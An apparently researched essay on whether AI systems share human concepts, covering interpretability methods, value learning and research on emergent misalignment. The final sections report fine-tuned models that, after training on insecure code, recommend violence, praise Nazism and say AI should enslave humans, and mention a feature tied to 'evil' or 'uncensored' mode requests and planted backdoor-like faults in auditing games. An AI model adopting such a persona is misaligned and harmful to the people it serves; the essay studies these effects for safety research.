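Davidad compares morality to integration in mathematics, where the idea is simple but working out particular cases takes many unrelated techniques. Alfour replies that, if so, we should see an agreed definition and whole classes of solved moral problems. Davidad cites the rights to life and property as examples of progress, and Alfour answers that both are full of exceptions that nobody can derive from a principle.

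Davidad's evidence is thin. He says his confidence returned after long conversations with language models, and Alfour points out that such conversations also change the person who has them. Alfour's test may be too strict, since people shared the concept of temperature long before they could define it. However, people had thermometers that gave matching readings fairly early, and ethics has nothing comparable.

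Readers of the LessWrong essay were divided too. One, who otherwise defended natural abstractions, guessed that "good" isn't one of them. Another suggested that social primates, who have to cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, converge on the concept, but that intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might not share it. A third objected that this confuses instincts with concepts, since people understand total selfishness and total selflessness without being either.

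The two conditions for a natural latent help separate two senses of "good" in this dispute. Any large sample of human writing will show fairly clearly that people praise kindness and condemn cruelty, so "what people generally call good" comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. A system that has to predict people also has strong reason to track it. "Good" in the sense that would settle a new case doesn't seem to meet the condition, because different bodies of human thought give different answers on questions like abortion and genetic enhancement, which Davidad and Alfour discussed at length.

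A capable AI is therefore quite likely to share our concept of what people usually approve of. But alignment would often require more than this, especially if such systems create situations that people have never had to judge.

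## Interpreting a network whose concepts people lack

If a network's concepts diverge from human ones, some interpretability methods will become less effective by a much larger margin than others. One common method requires a human concept at the start, while others require one only at the end, when someone has to describe the result.

### Where a human concept comes in

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal activity. To build one for the photo sorter, a researcher labels a few thousand photographs "cat" or "not cat" and records the activity z that each produces in one layer. The probe computes a weighted sum, w·z + b, and training adjusts w and b until the sum is positive for most cats and negative for most other photographs. Because people write the labels, they can't build a probe for a property that nobody has thought of, even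 if the network uses it to sort animals.

A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity as a sum of *features*, directions that ideally each respond to one thing:

z ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. Training minimises

‖z − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where the second term is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero. A photograph of a cat on a car bonnet might come out as 2.1 of feature 408 and 1.3 of feature 77. Someone then looks at the photographs that activate feature 408 most strongly and writes "cat" next to it. An alien feature could still turn up in the list, but it would have no name, or a name that fits the strongest examples and fails elsewhere.

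In a causal test, a researcher switches a unit or direction off, or turns it up, and records how the output changes. This requires no label or name. A safety team could discover that a certain direction makes a coding model more likely to delete its logs, and could switch that direction off, without knowing what it represents. But they would know its effect only on the inputs they had tried. To predict its effect on other inputs, they would need a description of what it represents.

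That description has to make sense to people. Anthropic (2025) defines the field as an attempt to describe a network's transformations "in human-understandable language". So even when a method detects an alien concept, the interpretation is incomplete unless people can learn that concept.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-known network that researchers have decoded used a method they hadn't taught it. The task was modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. We can get the same answer with angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock.

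In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these but kept failing on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it learned to answer nearly all of them.

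Its method turned out to be rotation, using five dials that turn at different speeds. On dial k, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × k × a / 113, and the five values of k were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network represents each number by its sine and cosine on every dial. It then adds the angles with the school identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for sines. Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

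Σ αₖ cos(360° × k(a + b − c) / 113),

where αₖ is the weight of each dial. For the right answer, every angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1.

With only one dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. On dial 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands only 3° from the right place, with a cosine of 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn. On dial 35, the same answer is 172° away and has a cosine of −0.99. If the cosines from all five dials are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and this one about 1.4.

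Nanda and colleagues found that the five dials accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. In a causal test, they removed the dials' five frequencies, and performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved performance, so the remaining variation was mostly noise.

Mathematicians already had the Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves, and this helped in interpreting the network. Rotation was an unexpected way to add, but the concept is familiar to anyone who has studied trigonometry.

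Networks trained on modular multiplication looked much harder to interpret than those trained on addition. Earlier researchers found that they seemed to use every frequency at once, with none of the neat structure that addition produces. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) showed that these researchers had been arranging the numbers around the circle in the wrong order.

A smaller case, using remainders after division by 7, shows how this works. Starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If they are placed around a dial in that order, 60° apart and starting with 1 at 0°, multiplying two remainders corresponds to adding their angles. For example, 2 is at 120° and 6 is at 180°. Their angles add up to 300°, which is the position of 5, and 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5.

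Nguyen applied the same reordering to a network that multiplied numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity pattern at a single frequency. Reordering the numbers raised that count to 496 without changing the network. Similar patterns appeared with ten different primes and in about 80% of repeated training runs.

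The evidence is less complete than for addition, because Nguyen reports no test of removing the important frequencies from the network. Nguyen also knew exactly what task the network had learned, and could use its algebra to choose which order to try. Nobody has that knowledge about most of what a language model computes. Still, the result is a good reason not to conclude that a network's concepts are alien just because people can't interpret them with standard tools.

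### A familiar pattern without the concept

Researchers can also see a familiar concept in a network that has no usable version of it. Language models represent whole numbers in patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which suggests that the models distinguish odd from even and track the last digit. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports these patterns in every trained system examined, from the largest transformers to much older word representations, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

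They then built probes to read the remainder from each number's representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for odd and even and 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of language network, was trained on the same text and scored no better than chance, although its pattern with a period of 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

A strong pattern can be useless to a probe. For example, suppose a network represents each number by a single value. This value is 1 higher for an odd number than for the even number before it, and it also rises by some amount from each even-odd pair to the next.

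| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if each pair adds 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Value if each pair adds 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

A cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even in the first row of values, but no cut-off does in the second, even though the difference between odd and even is still exactly 1. Fu and colleagues proved that the repeating pattern can be as strong as you like while a linear probe does barely better than guessing.

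In another experiment, researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only each number's overall frequency. The repeating patterns survived, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The patterns apparently come from how often people write each number, and people favour round ones. The patterns would presumably be different if we counted in base twelve. The systems share a pattern because they share human text, which fits the convergent abstraction hypothesis well.

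### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on interpreting image networks, conjectured that models don't become steadily harder to interpret as they improve, as Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. As models approach human ability, their concepts get clearer and the models become easier to interpret again. Beyond that point, Olah expected concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

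His evidence for the rise was that better image networks had clearer concepts. InceptionV1, for example, was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. But many of InceptionV1's neurons made no sense, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. This is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate those concepts.

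Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had studied some of the original examples with Olah. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with some newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

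This supports Olah's optimism about reading networks but not his explanation for the difficult stage. The small networks had coarse concepts rather than confused ones, and much of what made them hard to read came from their design.

Language models seem to have become far more readable too. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started counted only about 1.7% of neurons in a different model as interpretable. But the tools have improved along with the models, so we can't credit the whole change to better concepts.

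The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last of these would probably call the two jobs unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron didn't mention John. People wouldn't normally group a saint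 with a password cracker, but the grouping is easy to understand once someone points out the shared name.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used these neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models.

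Individually readable neurons don't make a whole model easy to read, though. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model. Its loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each needs to stay within that 2.9%. In the four families of standard design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

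| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed for each word or word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

A model's concepts could stay recognisable while a full account of any one prediction became far too long for a person to read. Interpretability would then get harder with scale even if AI concepts never diverged from ours.

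None of this tests the last part of Olah's conjecture very well, because a model working with ordinary text has little need for concepts that people lack. A better test needs a system that is clearly superhuman at something.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person, but it learned human concepts first. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which it learned many of these concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000 and rediscovered human opening theory soon after. Contravariance would predict something like this, since people had worked on the same hard task for centuries.

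In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. They used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, of different strength, preferred different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. They compared the network's activity, z, along the continuation it chose with its activity along those it rejected. Without using human labels, they then searched for a direction v that gave the chosen continuation a higher score, v·z, at every step. Among the directions that did, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total absolute value, which keeps most weights at zero.

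They filtered the concepts twice. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions that illustrated a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept's direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between top human players. That removed 27.1% of the rest, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would be left.

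Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's move sequences for those puzzles, and solved a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each solved only a few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles in each set for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. On those counts, the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player got only one more right. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's ideas, and the second set may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, which players sometimes mentioned in their notes and then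 rejected.

The players' comments are perhaps better evidence that they understood something new. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn to advance, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance left a weakness that, several moves later, made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

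The teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space and active pieces over winning back lost material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, though without all of the reasoning, but missed AlphaZero's move in a puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. Players learn early to bring the king to safety and not to give up a queen without enough in return, and these habits limit what they consider. On this account, AlphaZero's new concepts are mostly unusual combinations of ideas that players already have. This is some evidence for Olah's view that concepts keep changing beyond human level, but these concepts are only mildly alien.

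### What the readable examples leave out

We can't judge from the chess study how readable AlphaZero is as a whole, because Schut and colleagues deliberately kept the concepts that were easiest to teach. The 97.6% of concepts they discarded may include ideas that players already know, patterns that apply to only one position, and concepts too strange to teach. We don't know how many of each there are.

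Other research has a similar, unintended bias. Researchers publish the features they can describe, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and have little to report about a feature that nobody can describe. If half of a network's features were alien, the published examples might look much the same as they do now. Asking the model wouldn't necessarily help. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported in July 2026 that Claude can report on a small set of its representations, with a much larger amount of automatic processing underneath.

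People can also find meaning where there is none. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions because a standard analysis made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A sensible control is to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy's features get equally convincing names, the names aren't good evidence of anything the trained network learned.

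To estimate how much remains unexplained, researchers should choose neurons or features at random, try to describe each one, and count the failures. They can then test whether each description is detailed enough to reproduce the real activity's effect on the model. Suppose removing a neuron's activity raises a model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Researchers then replace the missing activity with values predicted from the written description alone, and the loss falls to 2.03. The description has reversed 0.07 of the 0.10 increase, or 70%.

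Tigges and colleagues did a version of this with descriptions written by AI agents. The descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that the method could at best have repaired, and only for strong activations. This is impressive, but it leaves 27% unexplained, compared with Cammarata's 2–4%. The figures come from different models and measure different things. "Names of places in Colorado" may summarize a neuron well without predicting how strongly it will respond to "Denver". In their other main result, the descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but this test was less demanding because it compared relevant passages with random text.

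Even a small unexplained part of a network could matter. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one word fragment, so if 3% of them were unexplained, that would be more than 8,000 neurons. In the addition network, the unexplained part was harmless noise, but Nanda and colleagues knew this only because they removed it and checked.

The choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to explain unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in new situations. Descriptions of neurons that work well on ordinary web pages may fail in those situations, just as networks that agree with people on ordinary photographs can be fooled by small, deliberate changes.

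Olah's team used an "auditing game" that comes closer to what a safety team needs. One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The success rate gives some indication of what the tools miss, whether or not the features they find have sensible names. But so far people have thought up the planted faults, which makes the game easier than finding an alien concept.

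### Unfamiliar concepts and unlearnable ones

A concept is unfamiliar if people don't have it yet but could learn it from examples, a definition or practice. It is unlearnable if no teaching would let a person recognise or apply it in new cases. Interpretability methods can handle unfamiliar concepts, though with some difficulty. People may even benefit from this. For example, in January 2026 Goodfire published work by Wang and colleagues that used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

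The grandmasters' lessons suggest a way to tell the two apart, which is to test people on new cases, teach them, and test them again. If they improve, the concept is learnable. If they don't, it could be because the lesson was too short, the examples were poor, or the researchers described the concept in the wrong terms. The multiplication network would have been very hard to teach to anyone before Nguyen reordered the numbers, but now it can be explained in a paragraph.

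Some concepts may be learnable in pieces but too large to grasp as a whole. A person can understand all five dials of the addition network and could work through a sum on paper, though they would struggle to do it in their head. Nobody could work through hundreds of thousands of neurons for every word. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 account of Anthropic's research, reports that people needed a few hours to understand what the tools revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words. This resembles Wentworth's more realistic worry, that a translation into human concepts exists but is extremely long.

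Hubinger thinks the fall in interpretability at the end of Olah's curve may come from relying on unaided people. If people had AI tools to help them read networks, interpretability might keep improving or at least level off. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and a person can check those descriptions against new text. Checking an agent's summary of a concept is harder when the person doesn't understand the concept.

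None of these studies has found a concept that people failed to learn after a serious attempt, but there haven't really been any serious attempts. The grandmaster who missed AlphaZero's idea about space had seen only four examples of it.

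## Teaching human values to a system with different concepts

Interpretability researchers try to express a network's concepts in human terms. Value learning requires the reverse translation, because the system has to represent what people care about using whatever concepts it has.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems have to share concepts, which they call concept alignment, before they can share values. In one of their examples, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes the tall glass has more juice. The child and an adult might struggle to agree on a fair share because only the adult has the concept of volume.

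But the adult can learn what the child wants without giving up the concept of volume. The adult only needs to know that the child judges the amount by height. So the example supports requiring that the learner can represent how the other person sees things, which is a weaker requirement than shared concepts.

### Learning from choices

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs reinforcement learning backwards. It starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it. If ζ is the path a person takes and R is a possible reward, Bayes' rule gives

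P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

A reward R becomes more plausible if someone pursuing it would probably have taken the observed path ζ. To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer usually assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans well.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how an observer can misread a person's preferences. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some of them because they are unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers fast food.

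An example with invented numbers shows how confident the observer can be in this mistake. Suppose the observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first, she can reach a bakery from the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes for fast food. When she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her favourite 95% of the time.

| Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of these three trips |
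|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely at the start, an observer who considers all of them will be 91% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who considers only the "yes" rows will be 95% sure that she prefers fast food.

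Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. Let T describe how the world really responds to actions, and T̃ how the person thinks it responds. The better observer infers the reward and the construal together, as P(R, T̃ | ζ). The paper also gives a limit on the cost of ignoring construals:

|v(with construal) − v(without)| ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

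The left side is the difference in how well the two observers would do if they acted in the real world on what they had learned. On the right, |R|max is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last term is the largest difference between T and T̃ in where any single action leads. The limit grows with all three, and especially fast as γ approaches 1, since the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

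This is an upper limit on the loss, not an estimate of it. It is uninformative for a mistake as stark as Alice's, because thinking an open door is locked makes the last term 2, its maximum. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is then 180, but the total discounted rewards from any two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20. Most of the case for worrying therefore comes from the experiments.

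In the simulations, people crossed three small grids to reach a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks stood in the way, some with a "notch" that let people through. The standard method and the method that also inferred construals did about equally well when the person understood the notches. Their results differed for a person who preferred the pink goal but treated the notches as solid, and so reached pink in only one of the three grids. The standard method inferred with high confidence that this person preferred yellow, while the other method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

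Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the three easier scenarios, 98–99% of them identified the preferred goal, and in the difficult one 70% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the construal method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, although four scenarios are very few for a correlation. The instructions had told them that a goal might seem inaccessible to someone who wasn't paying attention to the notches. So the study shows that most people can use this explanation once they have it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

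The algorithm had the same help, since the researchers had programmed in the one misunderstanding it needed to consider. They acknowledge that real situations contain countless more. Also, the observer in these experiments has more concepts than the person. The results don't rule out that a system with alien concepts could learn Alice's preference, as long as it could also represent the streets as she sees them.

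### Learning from ratings

People can also express their values by rating actions. The learner extends those ratings to unrated actions by giving similar actions similar values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests how much it matters whether the learner and people treat the same actions as similar.

Suppose people have given two actions the ratings y₀ and y₁. A Gaussian process, a standard method of predicting from similarity, estimates the value of a new action as kᵀK⁻¹y. Here k lists the new action's similarity to each rated action, K is the table of similarities among the rated actions, and y lists the ratings. Let the new action have the same similarity, c, to both rated ones. Let s be the variance of each rated action and p their similarity to each other. Then kᵀK⁻¹ works out as (c, c)/(s + p), and the prediction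 is

c(y₀ + y₁) / (s + p).

The p is there because two nearly identical actions provide less evidence than two different ones.

Suppose the rated actions are stealing from a shop and refusing to pay a taxi driver, both rated −2 on a scale from −3 to 3, with s = 1 and p = 0.2. The new action is keeping a wallet that someone has dropped. A learner that represents this as similar to the other two, with c = 0.6, predicts 0.6 × (−4) / 1.2 = −2.0. A learner with c = 0.1, perhaps because it groups actions by where they happen, predicts −0.33 and misses the harm. The second learner would choose keeping the wallet over a mildly rude action for which it predicts −1.

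An equally large error in p does less damage. If the first learner used 0.7 for p, it would still predict −1.41. Connecting new cases with the right old ones matters most.

To test this on real judgments, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". For each of ten values, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were. The learner then faced a *bandit* problem, in which it learns how good the options are by trying them. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of the human rating. It practised on 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

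The learner's similarities came from one of 20 language models and never changed. The models' similarity judgments correlated with human judgments at between 0.06 and 0.40. The next table shows how strongly this human-likeness was related to the learner's average score.

| Value | Correlation during practice | Correlation on new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
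| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Effect on social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Effect on popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities mostly helped more on new actions, as we would expect if they are mainly useful for extending ratings to unrated cases. For morality, the correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between practised and new actions. It was 0.50 for similarities among the practised ones, and this difference fits the formula. The exception was difficulty, for which Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect on new actions. They suggest this is because how hard an action is depends too much on who is doing it.

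Two further experiments make it more likely that the similarities caused the difference. In one, blending any model's similarities with the human ones improved its results. In the other, the learner judged similarity only by the length of the descriptions, and it chose immoral actions in about 594 of the 1,000 practice rounds, compared with 38 when it used human similarities.

The results on safety during practice were more mixed. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like similarities took slightly more actions that scored below 50. Wynn and colleagues report that most of these actions scored just below 50, and that the same learners took far fewer very bad actions.

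The correlations may also be weaker evidence than they appear. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.13 couldn't reach the significance the paper reports, so the calculation must count repeated runs of the same model as separate evidence. People may have considered right and wrong when judging which actions were similar, in which case the human similarities already contained part of the answer.

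The experiment's biggest limitation is that it kept the similarities fixed. A real network can change its representations as it learns, so it might start to connect the wallet with the theft after a few corrections. Fifty actions are also a tiny sample of what a deployed system might do. I therefore expect different concepts to make value learning slower and more error-prone, but the experiment can't show that they make it impossible.

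### Partial likeness and the U-shaped curve

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that systems learn worst when their representations are moderately similar to those of humans, and better when the similarity is either low or high. If they are right, making a system's representations more human-like could sometimes make it harder to teach.

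In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this object or to that one?" The student interprets each answer using its own representations. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries only

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. Dividing by this number shows how many answers the student needs.

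| Share of comparisons on which they disagree | Answers needed to convey 100 useful bits |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 188 |
| 30% | 842 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 70% | 842 |
| 90% | 188 |

A student that disagrees 90% of the time can agree 90% of the time by reversing every answer, provided it knows to do so. If it disagrees 50% of the time, its answers are no better than coin tosses.

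Sucholutsky and Griffiths then tested 491 vision networks against more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The most human-like networks were the best at learning new categories from a few examples, but the least human-like ones tended to beat those in the middle. The pattern was similar on a set of natural photographs that fool most networks. By one measure of human-likeness, the five most human-like networks got 60% right, the five nearest the average got 10%, and the five least human-like got 31%.

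The theory may not explain this result, though. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% disagreement, which is chance, but in the experiment it is at the average network. If the average network agrees with people more often than chance, the least human-like networks could disagree with people close to 50% of the time, where the theory predicts the worst learning. Something else about those networks might explain why they learned well. For example, all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low human-likeness and learned well from few examples.

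The finding that human-likeness is often sufficient but not necessary for good learning seems more reliable. The link between human-likeness and learning was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, so how closely a network resembles people when dealing with photographs is probably a poor guide to how well it would learn their values.

### Concepts that come before the values

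Developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict a vast amount of mostly human text, and only then train it to behave as they want. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that pretraining gives a model concepts like helpfulness and honesty very early. He contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't aim human motives directly at genetic fitness because people had no such concept until recently.

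In one experiment consistent with this, Wynn and colleagues gave nine large language models the bandit problem in words, without fixing the similarities. Most averaged less than one immoral choice during practice, and none averaged more than three. The correlation between human-likeness and average score was now only 0.1. But these models had already been trained extensively on human preferences, so we can't tell how much of their success came from pretraining.

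The standard reply is that a system can know what people value without being motivated by it. A con artist, for example, needs to understand honesty well. Carlsmith accepts this, but thinks human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives if the model has them early. How human-like those motives have to be is a separate question. Researchers can test whether human concepts affect what a model learns from later training, thanks to a surprising discovery about insecure code.

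### What models learned from insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, or *fine-tuning*, on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend violence, praise Nazi ideology and claim that AI should enslave humans. On selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

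The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The code was the same, so the model must have responded to something else. Betley and colleagues suggest it was the assistant's apparent intent.

This result would be surprising from a system whose concepts were completely unlike ours. Flawed file permissions and praise for Nazis have little in common, except that someone who would secretly sabotage your code might also say terrible things. In terms of the formula for ratings, the model behaved as though these actions were very similar, in a way that people would recognise.

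In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for this similarity inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity and compared how active its features were before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad code or bad advice. They then *steered* the model, adding a feature's direction to its activity or subtracting it, to see which features changed its behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responded to text by or about morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

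Several other important features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. The researchers also rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, and some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so Wang and colleagues suspect that this training drew on a representation the model already had.

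These concepts also made the damage easy to undo. After 35 training steps, each on four examples of secure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on harmful advice never got above 35%. Steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect. In a smaller Gemma model trained on bad medical advice, steering to strengthen a feature for polite uncertainty cut misaligned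 answers from 27.5% to 1.25%.

To find out where such features come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. Much of it concerned villains, domination and manipulation. They then fine-tuned models on some of these pages, with mixed results:

- Lightly edited human text never produced clear misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, from a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.
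- New questions and answers, which another AI model wrote using the same pages as inspiration, produced rates of up to 10.8% with mostly coherent answers.
- Questions and answers inspired by random pages had a weaker effect. In Gemma 3 27B they produced 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for the selected pages at the same training settings.

So both the villainous content and its form mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the model's role as an assistant to a character it learned in pretraining. They can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the AI's style of writing made the difference.

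The researchers also chose which features to test partly by reading descriptions of them, and most of the features that had changed most had no obvious connection with alignment. They could easily have missed an influential feature whose description was dull or meaningless. The human-like features do affect behaviour, but they may not be the whole explanation.

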